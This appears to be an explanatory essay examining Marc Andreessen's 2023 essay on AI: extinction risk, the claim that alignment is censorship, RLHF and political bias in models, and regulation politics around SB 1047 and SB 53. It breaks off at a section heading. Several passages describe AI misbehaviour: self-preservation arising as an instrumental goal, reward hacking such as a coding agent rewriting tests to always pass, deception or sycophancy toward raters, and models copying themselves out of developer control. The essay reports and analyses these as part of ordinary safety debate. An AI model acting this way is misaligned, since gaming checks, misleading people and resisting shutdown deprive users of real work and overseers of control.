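# Marc Andreessen's "Why AI Will Save the World" and the claim that AI alignment is censorship

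## What does the essay say about AI and its dangers?

"Why AI Will Save the World" is an essay of about 7,000 words that the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published in June 2023. Andreessen helped write Mosaic, an early web browser, and co-founded the browser company Netscape. He now runs the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) with Ben Horowitz and sits on the board of Meta, which owns Facebook. His firm invests in AI start-ups, so he has a financial stake in the subject.

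Warnings that AI could cause human extinction had reached the front pages that spring. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about AI for decades, had argued in *Time* that states should be ready to bomb data centres that break a ban on AI training. Then Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI, led the signatories of a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the newsletter Obsolete, the heads of the top AI laboratories also signed it, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, who had just asked a Senate subcommittee to regulate the technology. Shin (2023) reports in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* that Andreessen said he wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington and Brussels and he could not let it go on.

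AI safety is the effort to prevent serious harm from AI, including the loss of human control over it. AI alignment is the narrower job of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanent and drastic damage to humanity's future. At social media companies, "trust and safety" refers to the teams and rules that deal with abuse, fraud and forbidden content, and "content moderation" is the part of that work that involves deciding which users' posts to remove, limit or label. Andreessen combines the AI and social media terms, and uses "alignment" to mean control of what AI may say.

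### The outline of the essay

Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, argues that smarter people do better at nearly everything, from schoolwork and health to settling conflicts, and that intelligence got humanity out of mud huts. He expects AI to give everyone more of it. Every child will have an infinitely patient tutor, every scientist, doctor and head of government will have an assistant, and growth and wages will accelerate. Even wars will kill fewer people, he says, because commanders with better advice will blunder less. He concludes that building AI is a moral obligation. The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated the essay, objects that Andreessen counts only the successes of intelligence and leaves out the weapons. Jacobs adds that nations at war often kill on purpose, and that better information would help them do it.

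Andreessen explains the fear of AI as a moral panic, a contagious belief that some new thing will ruin society. He says that electric light, cars, radio and the internet each set one off. He grants that a panic can form around a real problem, but complains that it then makes the problem harder to think about. He also suspects that some of the alarm about AI serves commercial interests. The history of past panics cannot settle much, since he admits that many technologies did lead to bad outcomes. Jacobs asks whether anyone ever predicted such an outcome correctly, and where those people are in the archive of mistaken pessimists that Andreessen cites.

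Andreessen then rejects four fears: that AI will kill everyone, that it will wreck society through harmful speech, that it will take all the jobs, and that it will make inequality crippling. On jobs, he makes the standard economic argument that machines raise output per worker, prices fall, people spend what they save on other things, and new industries hire the workers who lost their jobs. He says people who expect permanent unemployment commit the lump of labour fallacy, which is to assume that there is a fixed amount of work to do. As evidence, he notes that by late 2019, after panics over outsourcing and automation, the world had more jobs at higher wages than ever. Nonzero's *Is Marc Andreessen just flat-out dumb?* objects that people who feared outsourcing worried that jobs would move between countries, and a world total cannot show whether they did.

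Andreessen argues that greed will keep AI from worsening inequality. The owner of a technology earns most by selling it to the whole world, he says, so prices fall until everyone has it and customers end up with most of the value. This is a decent argument about who gets to use AI, but a much weaker one about who controls it. When Andreessen repeated the idea on a podcast in 2025, calling AI "hyperdemocratizing" because it had some 600 million users, Nonzero replied that wide use is what would give the few firms behind it their power.

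Andreessen accepts one of the fears about AI, that bad people will do bad things with it. He still opposes restricting the technology, because he says it is only maths and code and has already spread too far to recall without a police state. He argues that existing laws forbid hacking, theft and bioweapons, and that defenders can use AI too.

Andreessen thinks the greatest danger is that China achieves global dominance in AI and uses it for authoritarian control at home and abroad. He therefore wants big companies and start-ups to build AI as fast as they can, without government protection from competitors, and open-source AI to face no regulatory barriers. He also wants governments to work with industry on defences against misuse, and the West to do all it can to beat China. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, asked him in *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about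 AI and How You Change the World* whether releasing models freely was compatible with a race against China. Andreessen answered that Chinese spies have so thoroughly penetrated the American laboratories that they probably get nightly updates anyway. That answers the objection to open source, but it also makes it hard to see how the West could stay ahead for long.

### "AI doesn't want"

Andreessen argues mainly that the fear of AI causing human extinction is a category error, because it gives AI a drive that only living things can have. Billions of years of evolution prepared animals and people to fight for survival, whereas AI is code that people build, own and control. It "doesn't have goals", he writes, because it is not alive, and it will no more come alive than your toaster will. In the Stratechery interview, he explained why being alive matters to the argument. Evolution works through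 conflict, so it wired living things for combat, while a machine contains only what its designers put there.

The argument is partly right. Intelligence alone doesn't make a machine ambitious or spiteful, and stories about robots that wake up and resent their makers do give machines those human traits. But the argument also depends on the premise that only living things can pursue goals, which is false in the sense that matters for safety.

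A system has a goal, in this sense, if it selects actions by how well they bring about some result and tries another way when the first is blocked. Engineers build such systems on purpose using reinforcement learning. They write a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome. The program tries out actions, and training strengthens the ones that raise the total. A Go program trained this way plays to win and beats people, whether or not it has feelings about winning. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio (2023) answers the objection that AI has no intentions by noting that most reinforcement-learning systems already have goals and that researchers routinely change them.

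Self-preservation can arise in the same way. Suppose a program earns a point for every order it fills. If someone switches it off at noon, it will finish the day with half the points, so a program that plans well enough, and can affect the switch, scores higher by keeping itself running, even with no fear of death. Bengio calls this a convergent instrumental goal, a subgoal that helps with almost any other goal, and he puts the pursuit of power and knowledge in the same class. He says only that such subgoals may emerge. Harm doesn't require malice either. Bengio borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who points out that humans are driving gorillas towards extinction while busy with other things. The essay's toaster comparison had also already been used to make the opposite point. A week before the essay, the AI Safety Newsletter (2023) summarised Bengio's view by contrasting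 AI with tools such as toasters and calculators, which serve only the goals of the people using them.

Andreessen could reply that engineers should then build tools and not agents. Bengio partly agrees. He is quite confident that a very capable system could be safe if it only answered questions and had no goals or autonomy, but he worries that such a system is easy to turn into an agent. In 2023 a program called Auto-GPT did this with ChatGPT by repeatedly asking it for the next step towards an objective and then carrying out that step. Whether AI has goals therefore depends on what people choose to build, and Andreessen wants that choice to be open to everyone.

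Andreessen also attacks the paperclip thought experiment, in which an AI ordered to make paperclips turns the whole world into them. The experiment assumes orthogonality, the idea that a system's intelligence and its aims can vary independently. Andreessen finds this absurd because he thinks a machine clever enough to outwit humanity would not be so stupid as to care only about paperclips. Thompson pointed out that Andreessen separates intelligence from aims just as sharply when he describes AI as vastly intelligent but without any drives. Andreessen replied that today's chatbots already reason well about morality. They do, but Bengio argued that an AI may understand what we want and still not do it.

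Jacobs points out a different weakness. Andreessen calls AI "infinitely compassionate" and says it will give children a machine version of infinite love, but a few pages later he describes it as mere code that wants nothing. These descriptions are hard to reconcile. If "compassionate" is only a way of describing useful output, then AI could also produce harmful output, and the fact that it is code doesn't rule that out.

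The author and podcaster Sam Harris challenged Andreessen on the same subject that month, in a conversation published as *Debating the Future of AI* (2023). According to Summify's summary, Harris argued that general intelligence brings autonomy and unforeseen goals, and compared the danger to builders crushing insects without meaning to harm them. Andreessen said that people could unplug a hostile machine. Harris doubted that a society could do so if its hospitals and finance depended on AI.

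### The cult charge

Andreessen also explains why he thinks intelligent people believe AI is dangerous. He suggests that some inventors of AI express remorse as a way of boasting about their work, as John von Neumann said of Oppenheimer, and that others are paid to worry. Above all, he argues that "AI risk" has become a cult, in a part of California with a long history of cults. He compares the beliefs of people who fear AI with a definition of millenarianism, the expectation of a coming transformation after which everything will be different, and concludes that they match. He links to a first-person account of life around two Bay Area organisations at the centre of that movement.

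If Andreessen is right about the subculture, that would be a reason to discount testimony that comes only from inside it, but not to think the danger unreal, since a cult can hold a true belief. Even Jacobs, who sees no plausible scenario in which AI kills everyone, says that shouting "cult" doesn't answer the question. He adds that Yudkowsky, whose support for airstrikes Andreessen treats as typical, is about as extreme as critics of AI get. *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a reply on the blog of another investment firm, Point Nine, similarly says that a compelling counterargument would be very welcome but that Andreessen psychoanalyses people instead.

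The diagnosis fits Bengio badly. He writes that he would really like to be convinced there is nothing to worry about, and that he had thought superhuman AI was 20 to 100 years away until ChatGPT and GPT-4. He then cut his estimate to between 5 and 20 years. He seems to be responding to evidence, perhaps too strongly.

Andreessen told Stratechery that expertise of Bengio's kind counts for little, because nuclear physicists were terrible at predicting what their work would do to society. Thompson asked whether the same might apply to Andreessen as the founder of Netscape. Andreessen conceded that it might, but said he was at least arguing for humility and for taking one step at a time. That is an odd way to describe the essay, which promises a material utopia.

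### What would count as evidence?

Andreessen's most serious objection is that the fear is unscientific. He asks what the testable hypothesis is and how anyone would know that a danger zone was near. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* did the most to spread this fear, and Andreessen complained to Thompson that it extrapolates over billions of years and offers nothing that could be measured.

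That is a fair demand to make of a forecast, and people were trying to meet it when he wrote. The AI Safety Newsletter that mentioned toasters also had an item on how to screen AI systems for extreme risks. Bengio broke his own fear into four statements, each on the assumption that regulation does not change:

- A: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford.
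- B: if so, someone will deliberately instruct such an AI to do something catastrophic.
- C: if A holds, someone will instruct one in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- D: even then, existing defences will protect us.

The rough probability of catastrophe is then

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)).

The middle term is the chance that at least one of B and C happens. As an illustration, if A is 50% likely and B and C are each 20% likely, the result is 1.8% when defences are 90% likely to hold and 9% when they are only 50% likely to hold. Two people who disagree only about defence can therefore reach results that differ by a factor of five. The inputs are still guesses, and Andreessen could fairly say that multiplying guesses isn't science, but statement A has a deadline, and events can prove it wrong. Bengio also distinguishes "unlikely" from "uncertain".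 He thinks the sensible response to a plausible scenario with unclear details is to investigate it.

Thompson asked Andreessen for a testable hypothesis of his own. Andreessen responded by asking whether the AI systems of the day were seizing control of their computers. He said he would change his mind if an AI "starts to do incredibly devious things that it has decided to do". His half-joking examples were an AI that builds its own chip plants or hires a hitman to kill him.

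Trained programs already do something like this on a much smaller scale. A reward function only approximates what its makers want, and training strengthens whatever behavior scores well, including tricks nobody intended. A cleaning robot that earns points for seeing no dirt can score well by covering its camera. Bengio worried that chatbots might have the same problem, because developers train them to please human raters, which is not the same as telling the truth. He thought this might even lead them to deceive. None of this comes close to a wish to kill anyone, but a program that is not alive can still pursue an end its makers did not intend, and it is hard to describe that without the word "goal".

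The same source offers Andreessen some support. Bengio did not think Auto-GPT was dangerous, even though it acted on its own, because the ChatGPT model inside it was not yet smarter than people. Andreessen's theory implies that a more capable model would be no more likely to turn on people than a toaster is. But by Bengio's reasoning, such systems are safe only as long as their capability is limited, and companies were spending billions of dollars to remove that limit.

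Andreessen has shown little sign of changing his mind. In *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen* (2025), a conversation with James Ellis, he still explained AI as code. In a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026), he says that both utopians and doomers expect change too soon, because a world of 8 billion people is messy. This is a better argument than the one about toasters, but it addresses when a danger might arrive and leaves open whether one could. In May 2026, in *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America*, he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that AI's long-term effect would be overwhelmingly positive. They also discussed the rise of AI agents, programs that take a goal from a user and work out the steps themselves. In June 2026, he told Navin Girishankar in *Beyond P(doom)* that many of the biggest obstacles to progress came from regulation,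 policy and infrastructure.

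## Is AI alignment social-media moderation under a new name?

Andreessen thinks people who fear extinction are confused. He is harsher about people who worry about what AI might say, because he believes they want to control speech. He already held this view on 3 December 2022, a few days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when he tweeted that AI regulation, AI ethics, AI safety and AI censorship are all the same thing. Global Nerdy's *Marc Andreessen's bad AI take* reproduces the tweet. The blog Chicago Boyz quotes his tweets from the days before and after, in which he predicted that the pressure to censor AI would far exceed the pressure on social media, and called the coming fight "World War Orwell".

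The essay on a16z's website develops the tweets into an argument. Supporters of alignment say AI should be aligned with human values, but people disagree about values, so Andreessen asks whose they mean. His answer is the values of a narrow slice of the American coastal elite, the same people who support trust and safety at social media companies. He says worries about hate speech and misinformation are moving straight from social media into AI. He allows for some limits on speech, since every country bans something and nearly everyone objects to child pornography and incitement to violence. But once a company has a system for restricting even the worst material, he says, government agencies and activists will keep demanding that it restrict more. He calls this slippery slope "an inevitability". He expects AI to become "the control layer for everything in the world", so he thinks the fight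 over what it may generate matters much more than the fight over social media.

The slippery-slope argument is the weakest step. Fortune (2023) pointed out that Twitter, which Andreessen praised as an exception, had rolled back many of its moderation decisions under Elon Musk, and that Andreessen gave no specific example of censorship going too far in AI. Restrictions can therefore shrink as well as grow, although at Twitter this took a new owner. His claim about AI as a control layer is more persuasive, but it also gives people a reason to care about alignment in the ordinary sense. If AI is going to help run hospitals and schools, it matters a great deal whether it does what the people in charge of them ask.

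That October, Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) listed "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "existential risk" among the names of what he called a six-decade campaign against technology and life. He counted "speech control and thought control" among his enemies, though he said these were bad ideas, not bad people. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) noted that Meta, on whose board he sits, has a large trust and safety workforce. It also said his quotation marks seemed to signal that the concepts themselves were fine. If so, he objects to how companies practise trust and safety, which is easier to defend than rejecting the whole idea.

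Andreessen's essay had mostly blamed outside pressure and a small group of "social engineers", but by December 2024 he was accusing the AI companies themselves. In an interview with Bari Weiss of The Free Press, which UnHerd (2024) reported, he said that the companies "were born as censorship machines" and that this was "100% intentional". He said that they had watched social media turn into a censorship machine over a decade and decided to build one from the start. He also said that large numbers of their employees write policies about what AI may say and encode them in the systems.

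According to the advocacy site MRC Free Speech America, Andreessen also said that the companies had brought in many social media censors to work on AI. The site's account includes no names or numbers. Even a head count would be easy to misread, because a company with hundreds of millions of users needs staff to deal with fraud and child abuse material, and some of them will have learned the job at a social network. Andreessen's claim needs evidence of what those people decide about political speech.

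### Where the word came from

Andreessen supports the charge by saying that the field recently changed its name from "AI safety", the term of people who feared that AI would kill everyone, to "AI alignment", the term of people who worry about social harms. According to him, the change annoyed the original group so much that some of them proposed the name "AI notkilleveryoneism" instead.

People who feared a catastrophe from AI introduced the term "AI alignment", so it did not begin as a new name for social-media moderation. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, had long called its subject "Friendly AI". According to a contributor to the discussion *When was the term AI alignment coined*, MIRI's drafts still used that name on 23 October 2014 but had switched to "aligned AI" by 20 November. The contributor remembers Stuart Russell suggesting the term,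 but another reports that Russell denies coining it. *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, a later discussion, traces it to an essay Russell wrote that November. The essay warned about capable machines that protect themselves while pursuing the wrong objectives, not about offensive speech. Arbital's *AI alignment*, an early reference article, compares alignment to pointing a rocket in a particular direction once you have built it.

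Andreessen is right that the word "alignment" later took on a broader meaning. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, defined an aligned AI as one that is "helpful, honest, and harmless". Under "harmless", the paper lists first that the AI should not be offensive or discriminatory, and second that it should refuse to help with dangerous acts such as building a bomb. So by the time Andreessen was tweeting about ChatGPT, at least one leading laboratory counted offensive speech as an alignment problem.

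But the people who applied the word "alignment" to chatbots were also worried about catastrophe. The same paper warns that more powerful AI could produce "truly devastating results". It also raises the concern that aligning extremely capable systems may be a very different task, and it presents work on current chatbots as practice for that task. Still, because the word covered both rude chatbots and catastrophe, anyone who first met it through chatbots could easily conclude that alignment was about manners.

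### One training method, two kinds of fault

The main technique in those years was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce the answers that human raters prefer. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into a model called InstructGPT. They worked in three steps:

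1. Contractors wrote good answers to sample prompts, and the model learned to imitate them. This took about 13,000 prompts.
2. The model wrote several answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and contractors ranked them. A second model, called the reward model, learned to predict the rankings by giving each answer a score.
3. The first model answered another 31,000 prompts. The reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely.

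The scores usually have a simple meaning. If answer A has the score a and answer B has the score b, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. The formula doesn't define a good answer, so that standard has to come from the raters and their instructions.

Training a model on human ratings involves the same arithmetic whether the raters are marking down slurs or faked tests. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a joke about the neighbours, and one of two drafts contains a slur. The rater prefers the other draft, the reward model learns to score slurs lower, and the chatbot uses fewer of them. If a user instead asks a coding agent to repair a program that fails a test, one draft might repair the program while the other rewrites the test so that it always reports success. A rater who reads the code prefers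 the real repair, the reward model learns to score the fake lower, and the agent fakes fewer tests. Askell and colleagues tried the same learning methods on a similar pair of tasks, judging whether Python code passes its tests and judging whether an action is morally acceptable.

The two cases differ in whom the training serves. The programmer wanted a working program, so penalising the fake gives the user what they asked for. The person who wanted the joke might have been happy with the slur, in which case the penalty protects the company or the neighbours and denies the user what they wanted. People also disagree much more about slurs than about fake tests. A novelist may need a slur in dialogue, and Askell and colleagues say that what counts as harmful varies between people and cultures. Andreessen's comparison with content moderation fits the joke fairly well but doesn't fit the coding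 agent at all.

The faked test is also harder to catch than a slur, which a rater can see on the page. A rater who reads only the agent's report will read that every test passed, and may well prefer the work that cheated. Training would then strengthen the cheating, just as a cleaning robot can learn to cover its camera so that it sees no mess. Researchers call this reward hacking, and much of alignment research is about problems like it.

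RLHF also doesn't have to make a model more prudish. When Ouyang and colleagues asked for respectful text, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request the advantage disappeared, and when they asked for toxic text, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. They thought its greatest limitation might be that it usually followed instructions, even when doing so could cause harm. InstructGPT followed instructions more readily than GPT-3, which would be a strange result if RLHF were a form of censorship.

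In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic instead paid crowdworkers to provoke a chatbot into toxic language or into helping with crimes such as a bank robbery, and to mark the more harmful of two replies. Other crowdworkers asked for ordinary help and marked the more helpful reply. The two aims conflicted so badly that a model trained to judge only one did much worse than chance on the other. Training on both worked better and produced an assistant that was helpful but refused some requests. Whether a model refuses a request therefore depends on which data its makers collect and which replies they reward, so it is fair to ask who makes those choices.

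The laboratories were open about this. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned InstructGPT to about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, who agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The researchers wrote the instructions and settled difficult cases in a chat room. They acknowledged that nobody can align a system to everyone's preferences at once. Bai and colleagues mostly let their crowdworkers decide what "harmless" meant. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic replaced human judgements of harm with those of an AI model working from a short list of written principles. Andreessen is therefore right that people inside these companies write policies down and encode them. He is also right that these people are few, but the contractors in Southeast Asia are not part of an American coastal elite.

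Andreessen goes wrong when he infers that whatever users experience must be intentional. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to reward humility about uncertain matters. They suspect this is partly why InstructGPT hedged even on simple questions, such as what happens when you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin. Nobody wanted the model to apply a reasonable instruction so widely.

### Do the models lean left?

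Andreessen's favourite example is the black George Washington that Google's Gemini chatbot drew in February 2024. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people and explained that it had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong. If that is true, Google meant to make the pictures more diverse, not to falsify history. Andreessen could fairly answer that a company with more varied politics would have noticed the problem sooner.

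An example from December 2022 supports Andreessen's case better. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, described ChatGPT's training as rewarding helpfulness, truth and inoffensiveness, and asked what happens when these goals conflict. ChatGPT would not say that men are taller than women on average, and he thought it had given an inoffensive lie instead of a truth that might offend. This comes close to what Andreessen means when he says that companies program AI to lie. It is also a failure of alignment by Anthropic's definition, which says an aligned AI should be honest.

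Single examples can mislead, so researchers have compared base models, which have only learned to continue text, with the versions that companies then train to answer questions. *Quantifying Generative Media Bias* (2024) had both kinds write news articles, and only the trained versions showed a significant political shift. GPT-4 and Llama 2-Chat were among the models that tended notably to write left-wing articles. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) found base models close to neutral and their trained versions significantly further left. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) placed three pairs of models on the same scale as respondents to an American election survey. The base models all came out near the political centre, and the trained versions all near the average strong Democrat.

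Researchers have also found the slant in reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during RLHF. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) tested open-source reward models on matched pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements, and the models scored the left-leaning ones higher on average. A chatbot trained on such scores would presumably drift left. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) quotes Meta's own statement that all leading models have historically leaned left on contested topics.

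Together these results support Andreessen on an important point, that the lean is real and that much of it seems to appear during the training that companies call alignment. How much is less clear, because base models answer questionnaires badly, which makes estimates of their politics very uncertain, as *Only a Little to the Left* acknowledges. A model that answers erratically can look neutral because its answers cancel out. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) compares the internals of Meta's Llama 3.1 before and after alignment training, and concludes that the training makes the model appear neutral but leaves its internal partisan structure intact. If so, some of the model's politics came from the text it had already learned from. Meta also used no reinforcement learning in Llama 3.1's alignment training, so RLHF can't account for all of the lean.

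In *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), the larger trained models still mostly landed in the libertarian left of the Political Compass, a questionnaire with one economic and one social scale. The study warns against treating this as proof that every model has a stable ideology. The libertarian result also fits poorly with the view that these models are the work of authoritarians, though a political questionnaire doesn't measure what a model refuses to say.

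None of this shows that anyone planned the lean. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* argues that the goals of alignment overlap heavily with left-wing and liberal principles. If you train a model never to offend or discriminate, you may move it left without meaning to. An unintended lean is less sinister than what Andreessen describes, but conservatives have no reason to find it reassuring, because it means the goals are not neutral.

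The best evidence that developers' values get into their models concerns foreign affairs. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) examined seven families of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. At six of the seven laboratories, training after the base stage moved answers towards the position associated with the developer's country or region. The base models were often much more neutral. This gives Andreessen good reason to ask whose values go in, but it doesn't support his answer, because the values seem to vary with the people doing the training.

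Researchers now use the same kind of training to reduce political slant. Anthropic published Paired Prompts, a test of even-handedness, in 2025. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) builds on it with 3,240 new pairs of prompts and answers from four editorial positions, ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. The method is to label each answer with its slant during training, then request an "UNBIASED" answer when people use the model. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) also tries to train out political bias. These projects would make little sense if alignment simply meant progressive censorship, though someone still has to decide what counts as unbiased.

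### The safety researchers' reply

Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF and co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, anticipated this argument. In *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications* (2022), written in the same month as Andreessen's tweets, he worried that companies would use alignment to make very inoffensive chatbots, and that people who found them frustrating would turn against alignment in general. He uses "alignment" in its ordinary sense, and says that if researchers succeed, each developer can decide whether its AI writes sexual content or gives political opinions, and customers can choose between developers. Christiano has his own views on such questions, but doesn't think it is an alignment researcher's job to settle them. He does want to stop developers from releasing systems with a significant risk of killing everyone.

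This is a good reply to the claim that alignment is censorship, because someone who wants a conservative chatbot, or one that refuses nothing, also needs alignment techniques to make a model behave as intended. It is a weaker reply to the worry about concentrated power. One reader objected that if only a few companies can afford to train the best models, they could all teach them the same ideology. Christiano answered that a company that put its own preferences above its customers' would probably break the law and would at least become a political target. He added that people who dislike how AI empowers their opponents should oppose AI development rather than hope that nobody can control it. Andreessen would not accept that advice. His own remedy is open-source AI, which would at least let people who dislike a company's choices retrain the model.

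Other safety researchers doubt that the two subjects are so separate. Stephen Casper accepts Christiano's worry about a backlash, but his *Existential AI Safety is NOT separate from near-term applications* rejects the idea that work on existential risk is separate from work on today's products. The coding agent example suggests he has a point, since reward hacking is both a nuisance for today's customers and a small version of what safety researchers fear.

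*Human-Compatible AI*, by Gardels, prints Russell's answer to the question "Whose values?" He was replying to an essay that argued humanity has no single set of values to align AI with. Russell says that nobody he knows in the field believes otherwise, and that "putting in values" is exactly the mistake he wants to avoid. He wants machines that learn what each person prefers and remain unsure that they have got it right. By values he means preferences about anything, so that machines "give me the right pizza and don't accidentally destroy the human race". Alignment therefore does not need an official morality. But Russell admits that when people's preferences conflict, someone or something has to make trade-offs, and arguments about speech are mostly conflicts of that kind.

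Some alignment work can even make chatbots more likely to offend users. Researchers try to train out sycophancy, a chatbot's habit of telling users what they want to hear, and a less sycophantic chatbot contradicts people more often.

The question of whose values go into a model is still open, though. Anthropic writes a constitution, which describes how its chatbot Claude should act and why, and trains Claude on it. A user who disagrees with the constitution can complain or switch to another company's model.

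## Do "bootleggers and Baptists" explain who wants AI regulated?

Andreessen divides the people who call for AI regulation into "Baptists," who sincerely fear a disaster, and "bootleggers," who expect to make money from the rules. The terms come from *Bootleggers and Baptists*, a 1983 article by Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission.

In 1976 Yandle joined a federal body that reviewed proposed regulations. He expected to teach the regulators some economics, but many of them already knew it. He was more surprised to find that some companies were afraid he would get rid of costly rules. He concluded that industry wants protection from competition, and that a well-designed rule can provide it while seeming to serve only the public. His example is laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobby for these laws, bootleggers like them because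 their legal competitors have to shut, and regulators are content because the laws are easy to administer.

In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle says that Baptists make the moral case in public and monitor enforcement, while bootleggers spend some of their expected profits on politicians. He thinks neither can succeed alone. A Baptist might want to stop people drinking on Sundays, while a bootlegger only wants to stop other people selling, so you have to look at the details of a rule to see whom it serves. Yandle's clues include rules that prescribe a technology instead of a result, tougher standards for new plants than for old ones, and exemptions for existing firms. In 1977, for instance, Congress made all new coal-fired power stations install expensive scrubbers, even if they burned clean coal. Both environmental groups and producers of dirty coal welcomed the rule.

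This suggests a rough test for AI laws. If bootleggers are behind a law, we would expect established companies to support it, and we would expect it to be harder on newcomers than on those companies.

### What Andreessen adds

Andreessen uses national Prohibition in the 1920s as his example, instead of Yandle's Sunday closing laws. His bootleggers are AI chief executives, who would make more money if regulation created a cartel of "government-blessed" vendors, protected from start-ups and open-source software. Prohibition is a poor model for that, because it put legal brewers and distillers out of business. A licence that only large firms could obtain would be much closer to Yandle's examples.

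Andreessen also says that the bootleggers win. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which was supposed to deal with banks that were "too big to fail". The same banks are now much larger, he points out. But banks can grow for many reasons, so their size alone doesn't show that the law helped them. Yandle is more cautious, and cites the economist Sam Peltzman's argument that no interest group gets everything it wants, because regulators have to balance competing demands and so serve at least part of the public interest.

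Andreessen's third change is to count safety researchers as bootleggers if they take a salary or grants "to foster AI panic". Yandle did notice bootleggers using moral arguments, as Baptists do, but he meant groups that stood to profit from the policy itself, like the corn growers who defended their ethanol subsidy by talking about global warming. A university researcher usually draws the same salary whether or not Congress passes a law. If being paid to hold a view is enough to make someone a bootlegger, the term also covers an AI investor who writes that AI will save the world.

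Andreessen's evidence for this part of the charge is a row of links under the words "paid to attack AI". Jacobs followed the link to Stanford and found that researchers already working there had set out to study the benefits and dangers of AI, and had reported many benefits along with some causes for concern. The link doesn't support Andreessen's claim, though Jacobs is harsh in calling it "a plain old lie".

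### Altman asks for a licence

Andreessen had a good reason to suspect the chief executives. Three weeks before his essay appeared, Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed to a Senate subcommittee a new agency to license AI systems above a certain level of capability. According to the rush transcript in Hendrix (2023), *Transcript*, the agency could revoke licences, and Altman wanted independent audits and tests for dangerous abilities, such as models copying themselves out of their developer's control. When a senator asked whether he would be qualified to run the scheme, Altman said he loved his current job and offered to recommend other people.

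Altman also asked that the law not stop start-ups, individual researchers or open-source projects working on less capable models. He suggested setting the threshold by computing power, which is easy to measure, or preferably by what a model can do, such as help create a new biological agent. He told the senators that he had no equity in OpenAI.

These exceptions address part of Andreessen's complaint. A small company making an app would not need a licence, but anyone who wanted to compete with OpenAI's best model, or to publish such a model openly, would. Those are the rivals an established company would most want protection from. But the established companies disagreed about licensing. IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, opposed a new agency and wanted rules for particular uses of AI instead.

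Congress did not create the licence, and Altman's emphasis changed. Fortune (2025) reported that at his next appearance before Congress, in May 2025, he warned against letting ill-considered regulation slow America down. He may never have wanted a cartel, or may have found he didn't need one.

### Who backed the California bills?

SB 1047, a California bill that State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, is a better test than testimony because companies had to take a position on an actual text. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take precautions against catastrophic harm, be able to shut their models down, and answer to the state's attorney general if they failed. Bengio, Hinton and Russell supported the bill, as did Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. Anthropic asked for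 amendments, got many of them, and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

This case counts against Andreessen's theory. Most of the companies that could best afford to comply fought the bill, alongside the investors who said it would crush start-ups. OpenAI said that rules of this kind should come from Washington, so it had not simply abandoned what Altman asked for, but it still turned down a bill that, on Andreessen's theory, would have protected it from competitors. The worry about open-weight models was more reasonable, because a developer can't take back a model it has published and can do little about what other people train it to do.

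One detail does favour Andreessen. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit whose political arm co-sponsored the bill, and had also co-founded a company that tests AI systems for safety. Critics said he stood to profit from the law, and he then gave up his stake. That stake was a conflict of interest of the kind Yandle describes, and much more specific than a complaint about salaries.

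Wiener then proposed a milder bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments reduced the number of people who qualify for that protection. Anthropic endorsed the bill, but OpenAI did not and urged Newsom to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead. Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs complained that the law could squeeze out start-ups and entrench the biggest companies.

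Anthropic's support for SB 53 could be a form of bootlegging. The company first published a safety plan in 2023, so complying with the law would cost it little and might cost a less prepared rival more. Yandle says that firms tend to like rules requiring technology they already use. But Anthropic's main rivals had also published plans, and the law's heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. SB 53 therefore burdens established firms more than newcomers, which is the reverse of Yandle's typical rule.

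### Anthropic as bootlegger

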